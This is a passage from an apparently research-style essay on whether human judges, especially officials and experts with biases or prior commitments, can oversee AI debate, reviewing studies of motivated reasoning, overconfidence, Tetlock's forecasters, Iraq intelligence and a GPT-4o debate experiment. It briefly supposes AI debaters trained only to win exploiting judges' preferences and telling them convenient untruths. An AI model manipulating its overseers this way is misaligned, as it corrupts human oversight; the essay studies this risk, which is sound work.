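The extra lines helped only the councillors who liked the result. When the private provider did better, its strongest supporters were right 77% of the time with one line and 92% with five. Its strongest opponents did no better with five lines than with one, so the gap between the two groups grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider did better, but that change could have been due to chance, and citizens showed no such pattern. This is therefore weak evidence that more information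 divides politicians, but stronger evidence that it failed to correct them.

Baekgaard and colleagues suggest that unwelcome evidence may cause discomfort that people try to reduce, that five lines may overload them, or that people who think harder may use the effort to defend a preference. As with the handgun table, a simpler explanation is that people check only what surprises them. The worse provider had more successes in every line, so when the public provider was the worse one, its supporters would have seen no reason to work out the percentages.

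If this explanation is right, an AI debate could help where the extra lines in the tables did not. An opponent could point out in one sentence that the public provider also had far more failures, which would give the confident councillor a reason to check. Nobody in the experiment heard from such an opponent. A debater who only added figures for its own side might help no more than the longer tables did.

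### Civil servants

Unlike elected councillors, civil servants are not expected to take sides. Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, adapted the Danish design for officials of the Flemish government in Belgium. Of the 1,556 managers, analysts and policy staff they invited, 438 completed the survey. The officials had to advise which of two organisations should provide road maintenance or elderly care across the region, using the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

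These officials were much more accurate than the Danish councillors. About 11% chose the wrong organisation when the names were neutral, 10.8% when the better one was labelled private and 5.5% when it was labelled public. These differences could easily be due to chance. In the two groups that saw the labels, officials' preference for public or private provision had no significant effect on their answers.

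However, the officials made too few errors for the experiment to reveal a modest bias. About 110 officials saw each version, so an error rate of 10.8% represents 12 people and 5.5% represents six. Attitudes predicted errors in only one group, which saw neutral names. Attitudes should have been irrelevant there, which suggests a chance result.

Migchelbrink and colleagues report that officials were less likely to recognise the better organisation when it was private than when it had a neutral name. This claim rests on a coefficient for an official with an attitude score of zero, which no official could have because the scale starts at 1. The actual error rates in the two groups were almost the same.

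A second experiment with the same officials tested whether political interest in their advice affected how they judged evidence. They advised on a contract for student housing after reading that political interest in their advice was limited, some or strong. Migchelbrink and colleagues expected more interest to make officials more careful, but found no significant effect on accuracy or on the influence of attitudes. Error rates were highest at the middle level of interest, though this may be chance. Reading about political interest in an invented case puts much less pressure on an official than working for a minister who wants a particular answer.

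The Flemish officials may have done better because of their training, or because they treated the task like the policy advice they write for work. The comparison with Danish councillors is only suggestive, because no experiment gave both groups the same table at the same time. Migchelbrink and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Lerusse and Van de Walle that found local politicians and officials about equally prone to motivated reasoning. Christensen and Moynihan found that making politicians justify their judgments strengthened their bias, so it is not a simple remedy.

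### Do elites and the public react alike?

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer looked for an overall answer by collecting experiments run on both elites and the public. The elites were mostly politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how each treatment, such as a new piece of information, affected the two groups.

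Of 162 such comparisons, 39 showed a statistically significant difference between elites and the public. If the two groups always reacted identically, about eight would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After a standard correction for running many tests, 19 differences (12% of the comparisons) remained significant. Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions.

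Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the broad result but questioned how much it shows. They removed 23 comparisons, such as those on non-political outcomes or on treatments nobody had expected to work, and combined similar results from the same study. Of the 90 comparisons left, 21 (23%) differed after the correction.

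Their main objection was that most of the treatments had hardly affected anyone. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and only 30 significantly affected the elites. If neither group pays attention to a paragraph in a survey, their reactions will match, but we can't infer from this how they would react to information they had absorbed. Of the 30 treatments that affected elites, 19 affected them differently from the public.

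That proportion, 63%, probably overstates the usual difference. Elite samples are often small, so an effect on elites has to look large to be statistically significant. Choosing only significant effects therefore selects some that look large by chance. Guntermann and Lenz say that 30 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

Small samples also make real differences easy to miss. The uncertainty in a comparison between elites and the public combines the uncertainty in both effects:

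SE(difference) = √(SE(elites)² + SE(public)²)

The standard error (SE) is roughly the typical size of a chance error. Suppose researchers show an argument to half of 150 officials and half of 1,000 citizens, and opinion is about evenly split. The standard error is 8.2 percentage points for the argument's effect on officials, 3.2 for its effect on citizens, and 8.8 for the difference between the two effects. That difference would have to reach about 17 points to be statistically significant. If the argument really moved officials 10 points less than citizens, the experiment would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

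Kertzer also compared the opinions of foreign-policy leaders and the public outside experiments, using 1,504 foreign-policy questions that American surveys asked both groups between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the kinds of people who become leaders.

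Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) takes this to mean that elites argue from the biases of their class and background instead of from their expertise, but the correlations don't establish that. Some of the knowledge that separates a diplomat's view from a typical voter's may come from education, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect of knowledge along with the effect of class. The correlations are still a reason not to assume that an official's unusual opinion must come from special knowledge.

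### Where foreign-policy staff differ

A newer experiment found large differences between officials and the public on the use of force. In *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, Scholten and Zhirkov (2025) recruited 147 US State Department employees through LinkedIn advertisements, along with 985 members of the public. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary countries and chose the country in each pair against which military action was more justified. The researchers varied the countries' features at random so that they could estimate each feature's separate effect on people's choices, a design called a conjoint experiment.

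| Feature of the target country | Effect on the public (percentage points) | Effect on State Department staff (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A democracy, compared with an autocracy | −3.3 | −15.9 |
| A US ally, compared with a non-ally | −5.9 | −21.4 |
| High trade with the US, compared with low | −0.6 | −7.6 |
| A strong military, compared with a weak one | +4.1 | −2.1 |
| Mainly Christian, compared with mainly Muslim | −0.8 | −0.7 |

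Diplomats were 15.9 percentage points less likely to choose a country as a target if it was a democracy, while citizens were only 3.3 points less likely. Some of the difference may arise because citizens paid less attention, since people who choose at random weaken every effect in their group. Inattention alone would not explain why a strong military made the public more willing to support a strike but had no clear effect on the diplomats. Education does not fully explain the difference either, because the effect of democracy among members of the public who had been to college was 5.4 points, about a third of its size among the diplomats.

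The diplomats were expressing preferences, so no answer was right or wrong. Scholten and Zhirkov leave open whether those preferences reflect knowledge about democracies and trade or a shared orthodoxy, but a debater could exploit them either way. In the air-defence case, a debater trained to persuade diplomats would learn to mention B's elections and its alliance with A at every opportunity, whether or not they affected the chance of an attack.

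Officials reacted less strongly than the public to a poll about a real crisis. In the winter after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Peez asked 253 staff of the US executive branch and 1,004 members of the public whether they supported more sanctions on Russia (*Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*). Some first read that 80% of Americans did. Among those who did not read this, 68.0% of the staff and 54.8% of the public were in favour. Reading it raised support by 8.3 percentage points among the staff and 15.6 among the public.

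The staff may have been less inclined to follow the crowd, but more of them would have supported further sanctions anyway, which left fewer to persuade. Among those who would otherwise not have supported more sanctions, the poll persuaded the equivalent of about 26% of the staff and about 35% of the public. The gaps between the two groups also shrank when Peez compared the staff with citizens of similar backgrounds, as Kertzer's results would suggest.

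Foreign-policy elites can also be wrong about what the public thinks. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of American surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 members of the elite and 13,687 members of the public. The elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was. A minister with the same misconception might accept a debater's claim that voters would never forgive the shipment. An opponent could correct him with a poll, since debaters can look up public opinion, unlike C's intentions.

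### How sure officials are

An official can read a table correctly and still be too confident about what it implies. Friedman measured overconfidence using 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were students at four defence colleges, which built the survey into their courses, so in most year groups more than 90% took part. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but some were forecasts.

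Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The pattern held in all 19 year groups, among soldiers and civilians, and among Americans and others. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys.

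The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering "50%" to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Friedman calculated that 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

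Officials who answered in words made similar errors. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, while those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The gap between these figures is one sign that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman tested this with paired questions. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%.

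A minister might therefore give inconsistent answers to "Will C attack?" and "Will C hold back?" after reading the same debate. With a bias of this size, each estimate would be about five points too high on average. The bias could be smaller when two debaters argue for the two possibilities, because the judge has to consider both, but Friedman's officials saw only one statement at a time.

Overconfidence was easy to reduce. At the start of some surveys, a random group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been far too sure of themselves and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always answered "50%". Each official took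 only one survey, so Friedman could not test whether the improvement lasted.

These were quick answers to a survey, and an official would take longer over a real decision. Friedman argues that first impressions still influence later judgment, and that leaders often decide without much formal analysis. But intelligence agencies' written forecasts are not consistently overconfident. He cites a study by Mandel and Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident, and one by Miller, which found that 199 American judgments on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Drafting and review may restrain the analysts. A minister who reads an AI debate and gives a verdict the same afternoon, without those steps, is more like Friedman's students than like the analysts.

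### Why overconfidence is a different fault

Overconfidence exaggerates whatever the evidence suggests, while motivated reasoning pushes a judgment towards the welcome answer. The two can look alike in a single verdict. A simple formula shows how they differ:

stated odds = m × (warranted odds)^c

The warranted odds are those that the evidence supports. A judge with c greater than 1 is overconfident, and a judge with m different from 1 leans towards one answer regardless of the evidence. (The earlier exponent w measured how much weight a judge gave to new evidence, while c applies to the final judgment.) Suppose one minister is overconfident but doesn't lean towards either answer, with c = 3 and m = 1, and another wants to conclude that C will attack but isn't overconfident, with c = 1 and m = 2.

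| Chance of an attack that the evidence supports | Overconfident minister | Minister who wants to conclude "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 75% |
| 40% | 23% | 57% |

The two ministers give almost the same answer to the 60% question. On the 40% question, the overconfident minister is too sure that C will not attack, while the motivated minister thinks an attack is more likely than not.

A warning about overconfidence should lower c, but it gives the motivated minister no reason to favour a different conclusion. He might even become more cautious about reports that C is peaceful but not about alarming ones. We should therefore not expect Friedman's training to correct the Danish councillors' bias. The two studies also measured different things. The councillors did not state how confident they were, and most of Friedman's statements gave officials no obvious reason to prefer one answer.

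Debate may also reduce overconfidence more than it reduces motivated reasoning. A competent opponent gives the judge reasons to doubt whichever side he favors, but a judge who wants one side to be right can still rely on the arguments made for it.

### Would strategic expertise protect a judge?

The most hopeful evidence about professional training comes from a 2016 study in which Kahan and colleagues tested whether politics affected the professional judgment of lawyers and court judges. According to Migchelbrink and colleagues' summary, the study found no statistically significant evidence that political preferences influenced either group's decisions. This is surprising because, under Kahan's own theory of identity protection, skilled reasoners should be the most biased. Legal training seems to teach people a way of reading a case that they can apply whatever their politics.

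Finding no significant bias doesn't prove there was none, as the small number of errors among the Flemish officials illustrated. Legal questions also differ from strategic ones in ways that could explain why court judges showed no significant bias. Court judges work from a text that everyone can read, with shared rules for interpreting it. They usually give written reasons, and a higher court may overturn their rulings. They may never learn whether a ruling was right, but they regularly learn whether other trained lawyers accept their reasoning.

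Strategic officials get some of this, since colleagues criticise their drafts and intelligence services have rules for handling sources. But they have no agreed method for inferring C's intentions from its troop movements, whereas court judges have rules of interpretation for getting from a statute to a ruling. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence in strategy. Every official in A's defence ministry may expect C to back down and be wrong, whereas if court judges of both parties interpret a law the same way, that may be most of what anyone can ask of them.

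Expertise could therefore remove party bias without reducing overconfidence. Friedman's results fit this, since the officials he studied were professionals in the subject and their certainty still far exceeded their accuracy. He thinks a lack of explicit feedback is at least part of the reason. Without it, people can remember their successes and explain away their failures.

Officials get more feedback on some parts of the air-defence question than on others. An officer who estimates how long B's crews will need for training finds out within a year whether he was right, and after enough such estimates he could learn how far to trust his judgment. He will get very little such feedback on C's intentions, and a good record on training times might even make him more confident about C than he should be.

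## How do earlier commitments shape what experts and governments accept as evidence?

A prior commitment is a position that someone has already taken or acted on and would lose something by giving up. An official in A may hold a theory of how states behave, have made a public forecast, or have started a policy, and would lose more by abandoning some of these than others. An official with a good record also has a reputation to protect when making a judgment.

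Suppose his theory is that C attacks only neighbours it thinks are weak. He has used it for twenty years to make sense of C's wars, treaties and speeches, and if he gave it up, he would have to rethink all of them. A forecast such as "C will attack before winter" is narrower. He could drop it and keep the theory, but anyone can check it and his rivals will remember it. Other people also act on a policy. Once A has announced the shipment, B may move its own batteries to another border, so cancelling would leave a gap, and parliament would want to know why he had recommended the shipment.

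Some of these consequences are good reasons not to reverse a decision. If cancelling would expose B, A should count that against cancelling. But it has no bearing on whether C already intends to attack, and A makes a mistake if it lets the consequences of changing course influence its judgment of C's intentions too.

### Holding experts to their own odds

People can reconcile a flexible enough theory with any outcome. In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2007) recalled noticing this among political advisers in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse contradicted their predictions, advisers on both sides explained the errors away.

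Tetlock went on to collect tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). He published early results in a 1999 article, *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Possible Pasts and Probable Futures*, and the full study in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In the article, experts whose forecasts had failed kept most of their confidence in the theories behind them.

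Tetlock used experts' own answers as the standard for showing that they had changed their minds too little, so that they could not dispute it. Before the outcome was known, experts said how confident they were in their view of the forces at work, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. From these answers, Bayes' rule gives how confident they should have been in their view once they knew the outcome.

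Suppose an expert is 70% confident that C backs down when it meets resistance. The rival view is that C lashes out when it feels cornered. Before A sends air defences, the expert estimates a 20% chance that C will attack after the shipment if his own view is right, and an 80% chance if the rival view is right. A sends the air defences and C attacks. The attack was four times as likely on the rival view, so the odds he gives his own view should fall from 7:3 to 7:12, and his confidence from 70% to about 37%. Because he supplied every number, he cannot complain that someone else exaggerated the evidence.

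Tetlock's experts differed mainly in their style of thinking. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called those who apply one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs" and those who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, reports that after a surprising result, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount their own odds required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs changed their estimates in the wrong direction. At those rates, the expert on C would end at about 50% if he was a fox and 64% if he was a hedgehog.

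The ordinary citizens in Hill's study seem to have done better than either group, moving 73% as far as Bayes' rule required. But the measures differ, and Hill's participants were learning political facts and had no theory of their own to defend.

Collins notes that the experts were filling in a survey, with no serious stakes and no public shaming. Their resistance therefore probably came more from attachment to a theory than from fear of embarrassment. A minister whose forecast is on the parliamentary record has both motives. But experts giving quick answers to a researcher may not have thought hard about their odds, and someone who regrets a careless answer has an excuse for not sticking to it.

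Tetlock found that experts rarely considered the rival view unprompted and almost always calculated the odds as if their own interpretation were correct. An AI debate could help, since one system would argue from the rival view. But in his updating exercise, Tetlock had already made experts estimate the odds if the rival view were correct, and the hedgehogs, who build their thinking around one idea, still hardly changed their beliefs. Hearing the other side's case may not be enough to change the mind of a judge who thinks this way.

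Foxes can be more prone than hedgehogs to overestimate the likelihood of detailed scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. When he asked the question simply, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the possible outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendum results and economic downturns, and the probabilities added up to 158% on average and 209% among foxes. After the experts adjusted their figures to total 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. People who easily imagine how each outcome could happen can end up believing too many of them, so a debater who offers detailed scenarios might mislead an open-minded minister more than a stubborn one.

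Hedgehogs' errors also tend to cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. Their average was about as accurate as the foxes' average, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. A government can benefit from this if it consults hedgehogs of different schools, but not if it relies on a single hedgehog's verdict.

### "I was almost right"

Experts whose forecasts had failed gave Tetlock a range of defences. The table applies five of them to an expert in A who predicted that C would attack within a year. The year has passed without an attack.

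| Defence | What the expert might claim | When it would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| "I was almost right" | C's president signed the order, then cancelled it | There is evidence of the order, and the expert would excuse an opponent's near miss too |
| "Only the timing was off" | C will attack next year | The theory implies an attack but no date, and the expert now accepts a new deadline |
| "Conditions changed" | An earthquake kept C's army busy | The forecast depended on conditions that the expert stated beforehand |
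| "I made the right mistake" | It was safer to expect an attack | He offers it as a reason for having prepared, not for having stated a high probability |
| "Politics is unpredictable" | Nobody could have known | He treats his own successes as partly luck |

Some of these defences are legitimate. An expert who gives an 80% chance of an attack expects to be wrong one time in five, and if C really did sign the order, his theory came closer to the truth than the peaceful outcome suggests. Scientists also protect good theories from awkward results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unknown planet. They worked out where it should be and found Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought such defences reasonable when they lead to new predictions that come true. "C will attack next year" might meet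 that standard if the expert also says what C will do in the meantime, but not if he just repeats the forecast every year.

Tetlock changed his scoring in response to the defences, for example to allow for near misses and mistakes on the safe side. None of the changes closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Some hedgehogs said that he had judged their forecasts too early and that later events would prove them right, but they came from opposing ideological camps, so only a few of them could turn out to be right.

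The experts applied these defences selectively, which is more damaging than the defences themselves. Many asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost none extended the same excuse to people whose different predictions had also failed. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, which left them less reason to learn from their errors.

They applied similar double standards to new evidence. In another of Tetlock's exercises, specialists read about imaginary discoveries in the Kremlin archives that would support either a liberal or a conservative account of Soviet history. They found more fault with the researchers' methods when the discovery contradicted their own account. Surprising claims do deserve a closer look, but a judge who checks only the documents that contradict his view will be left with unexamined evidence for it.

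Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought agree on their bets in advance and receive scores for honouring them. Experts could still use all five defences, but using one to avoid honouring a bet would lower their score.

### Reading a rival's intentions

Theories may also affect recommendations in crises. In a study reported in *Challenges to Creative Thinking*, American military officers chose a response to a crisis and explained their choice. Most reasoned in terms of power and interest, and more than a third in terms of liberal or moral principles. The theory an officer voiced correlated with whether he or she recommended standing firm or a limited strike. The correlation does not show that the theory came first, since officers may have chosen a response and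 then found a principle to justify it.

Theories about another actor's intentions are unusually hard to disprove because nobody can observe those intentions directly. *From Prediction to Learning*, an article on how security experts learn, criticises the habit of treating other actors' intentions as private information that can't be studied empirically. An expert who does this can keep the same opinion of an actor whatever that actor does, and regard his refusal to update as caution.

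*In the Eye of the Beholder*, by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), uses about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge their rivals' intentions. It compares British assessments of Nazi Germany with the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo tested whether observers judge a rival's intentions by its costly actions, by its military strength, or whether they notice different things depending on who they are. The documents strongly supported the third explanation, which she calls selective attention, and gave mixed support to the other two.

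Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff to count and were used to counting. Leaders relied on their own theories and needs, sometimes ignored costly signals, and gave more weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of the other leader. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo adds that leaders often disregarded their own experts' assessments.

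Vivid information can mislead leaders or help them. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped convince him that the Soviet Union was changing, and he recognised this sooner than many people who judged the country by its missiles. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, watched the same events and stayed suspicious. Presidents can also change their minds abruptly. Carter said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office.

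Archives show what leaders said more reliably than what influenced them. A president who has already decided to trust his counterpart may cite a friendly meeting because it makes a good explanation. Still, most of the documents were not written for publication, and the pattern held in three quite different cases.

A policy already under way also affects which intelligence leaders welcome. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises an argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis that presidents want clear and supportive intelligence because they have to sell their policies to the public and because they sleep more easily if one policy looks plainly better than the others. Even good news can be unwelcome. The CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that a communist victory in South Vietnam would not lead to communist takeovers elsewhere in the region, which weakened one of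 the main arguments for the war he was fighting.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear part. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March 2003, and investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) reports that some critics blamed the agencies for exaggerating Iraq's capabilities, while others argued that White House pressure had led intelligence chiefs to inflate the threat.

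Three official inquiries examined the error within two years of the invasion, and their findings on its causes overlap.

| Inquiry | Analysts' assumptions | Political pressure | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee, July 2004 | Analysts presumed that Iraq had active programmes and read ambiguous evidence as proof | No evidence that officials pressed analysts to change their judgments | No agents in Iraq reporting on the weapons after 1998 |
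| Butler review, UK, July 2004 | Britain had underestimated Iraq before 1991, and analysts now leaned towards the worst case | No deliberate distortion, but the government's public dossier did not make the intelligence's limits clear | Serious doubts about several of the main informants |
| US presidential commission, March 2005 | Analysts came to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons | No analyst changed a judgment under pressure, but the climate discouraged doubt | Heavy reliance on "Curveball", a defector who invented his story |

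Analysts' assumptions affected which sources they believed and how they interpreted physical evidence. Curveball, an Iraqi engineer living in Germany, described mobile factories for biological weapons. American analysts could not question him themselves, but his story fitted what they expected of Saddam Hussein, and they believed it. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for rockets.

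The clearest failure to update came after the estimate. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, and many officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. One empty site is weak evidence. Suppose an official is 95% sure that the weapons exist, and that if they do, each visit to a suspected site has a 20% chance of finding them. After one fruitless visit, he should still be about 94% sure. After ten, he should be about 67% sure, if each visit was an independent chance of finding something. His confidence can reasonably fall slowly, but a fruitless visit should never raise it, because inspectors are certain to find no weapons if there are none. The Butler review expressed surprise that neither policymakers nor the intelligence agencies had re-examined the intelligence in early 2003, as the negative results accumulated.

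The inquiries' findings on political pressure are narrower than they may appear. The presidential commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, and the Senate committee left that subject for a later report. Both looked mainly for analysts who had changed a judgment because someone pressured them. An analyst who knew what the White House wanted and left a doubtful paragraph unchanged might not have called this pressure, or even noticed it. Several Democratic senators on the committee disputed its finding for similar reasons.

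There is also good evidence that political pressure was not the main cause. Intelligence services in France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war, believed that Iraq had some of these weapons. American estimates became firmer between 2000 and 2002, which fits growing pressure, but Curveball's reports arrived in the same period and could also explain the change. Most likely, the assumptions would have produced a mistaken estimate even without political pressure, and the political climate made that estimate more certain and harder to question.

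A correct estimate of Iraq's weapons might not have stopped the 2003 invasion. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) reports the argument of Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, that the intelligence agencies' views of Iraq's intentions contradicted the case for war. The agencies thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, or to give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded. They also rejected the claim that his regime was an ally of al-Qaeda. If Pillar is right, the administration disregarded these judgments while accepting the agencies' mistaken weapons estimate, which supported its policy.

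Hindsight makes all of this look more obvious than it was. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden parts of its programmes from inspectors after 1991, so analysts had good reason to be suspicious. Before 1991, the agencies had underestimated those programmes. Jervis (2006), in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*, reviewed the official reports and argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. Investigators who know that an estimate was wrong will search its history for faults and find some. To show that those faults caused the error, they would have to compare that estimate with ones that turned out to be right, which may have contained just as many thin sources and untested assumptions.

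### A minister who has already recommended the shipment

Suppose that the minister in A has told the cabinet to send the air defences and now has to judge an AI debate on whether to go ahead. No experiment has tested a judge of an AI debate in this position, so the conclusions below are inferred from evidence about experts who gave forecasts to a researcher and governments that no AI was advising.

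The minister is 80% sure that the batteries would make an attack less likely. By the standards he set beforehand, the debate should bring him down to 50%. If he moves as far as Tetlock's foxes did, he will end at 62%, and if he moves like a hedgehog, at 74%. If he needs 60% to stand by his recommendation, he will stand by it in both cases. Even these estimates may overstate how far he would move, because Tetlock's experts were reacting to events, which are harder to dismiss than arguments.

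Sticking to the recommendation would not prove that he had ignored the argument, since reversing a policy has real costs. The earlier rule for sending the air defences needs one more term:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > K − R

R is the harm that cancelling would now do to A and B, for example because B has already moved its own defences. Suppose that L, the harm from an attack on B, is 100 and that K, the cost of sending the batteries, is 12. If the batteries cut the chance of an attack by 9 percentage points (p₀ − p₁ = 0.09), they reduce the expected harm by 9, which is too little to justify a new shipment. But if A has already promised the shipment and R is 4, the total benefit of continuing is 13, which is enough. The minister could therefore accept everything the opposing system said and still send the batteries. His own embarrassment does not belong in R, though he may be tempted to include it. A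 better sign of bias would be that his estimate of p₀ − p₁ stays high because he needs it to be high.

He would probably discount most heavily the arguments that C never intended to attack, which would make the shipment pointless, and that the batteries would provoke C, which would make his recommendation dangerous as well as mistaken. If the opposing system cites a quiet month on the border, he may say that C is hiding its preparations or that the promise of air defences has already deterred it. Either could be true. But if he would also have taken a tense month as proof that B needs the batteries, activity on the border can no longer help him judge whether it does.

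He is also likely to ask harder questions about the sources for these arguments than about the sources for arguments on his own side. If a meeting with C's president alarmed him, a written debate about fuel stocks may do little to change his mind, even when the fuel stocks are better evidence than the meeting.

The adviser should be easier to persuade with arguments that let him keep most of what he has said. He can accept that B's crews need nine months of training, because this delays the shipment without showing that he was wrong to recommend it. He might even stop supporting the shipment if the AI arguing against it said that his advice was sound at the time but C had since changed its behaviour. A debater trained only to win would have reason to tell him this whether or not C had changed.

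## Does a debate between AIs correct judges who start with a wrong belief?

A good debate should change the minister's mind if he was wrong to recommend the shipment, but not if he was right. Two experiments tested this by recording human judges' answers before and after a debate. One covered claims about COVID-19, and the other covered science and technology. A third experiment, with only AI judges, used moral questions that have no correct answer, so it is relevant to the part of the minister's decision that evidence can't settle.

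### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

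Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then spent about 11 minutes with GPT-4o, which acted either as two opposing debaters or as a single consultant, and answered again afterwards. Judges could ask questions in each of three rounds. The researchers gave GPT-4o web pages to cite, reliable ones for the true answer and misleading ones for the false answer, but judges could not open them. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the consultant argued for the right answer in just under half of its sessions.

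| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the study's abstract presents these figures as each group's improvement. Debate improved the two groups' accuracy about equally, by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. Among sceptics, debate's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

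Judges who started with the correct answer often abandoned it when a lone consultant argued against it. They kept it in only 49.3% of 140 such sessions. Mainstream judges kept it in 39.5% of theirs and sceptics in 60.9%. The sceptics' distrust of official advice may have protected them, although it hardly stopped them accepting good advice. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, 72.1% of sceptics' answers changed to the correct one, compared with 77.5% of mainstream judges'. But a statistical test found no significant difference in how the choice of procedure affected the two groups (p = 0.13), so the contrast may be partly luck.

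Consultancy, in which judges talk to a single adviser, also left them too sure of themselves. Their average Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, when answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. With debate, the average improved from 0.272 to 0.231.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. All 68 judges did their consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They started out only slightly better informed, with initial accuracy about two points higher, but they may have been harder to fool. The 6.9-point gain within the debate sessions does not depend on the comparison with consultancy, though less careful judges might have gained less.

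The study shows that sceptics can learn from a debate on a subject they feel strongly about, but not that debate changed their minds about vaccines or anything else that made them sceptics. They started with nearly as many correct answers as mainstream judges, so their general outlook must have had little effect on how they judged most of the claims. For example, a sceptic can accept that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones without conceding that either works.

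### Weak beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues (2026) tied judges' general beliefs more closely to the questions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, wrote ten pairs of statements on each, and collected 507 decisions from human judges. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice.

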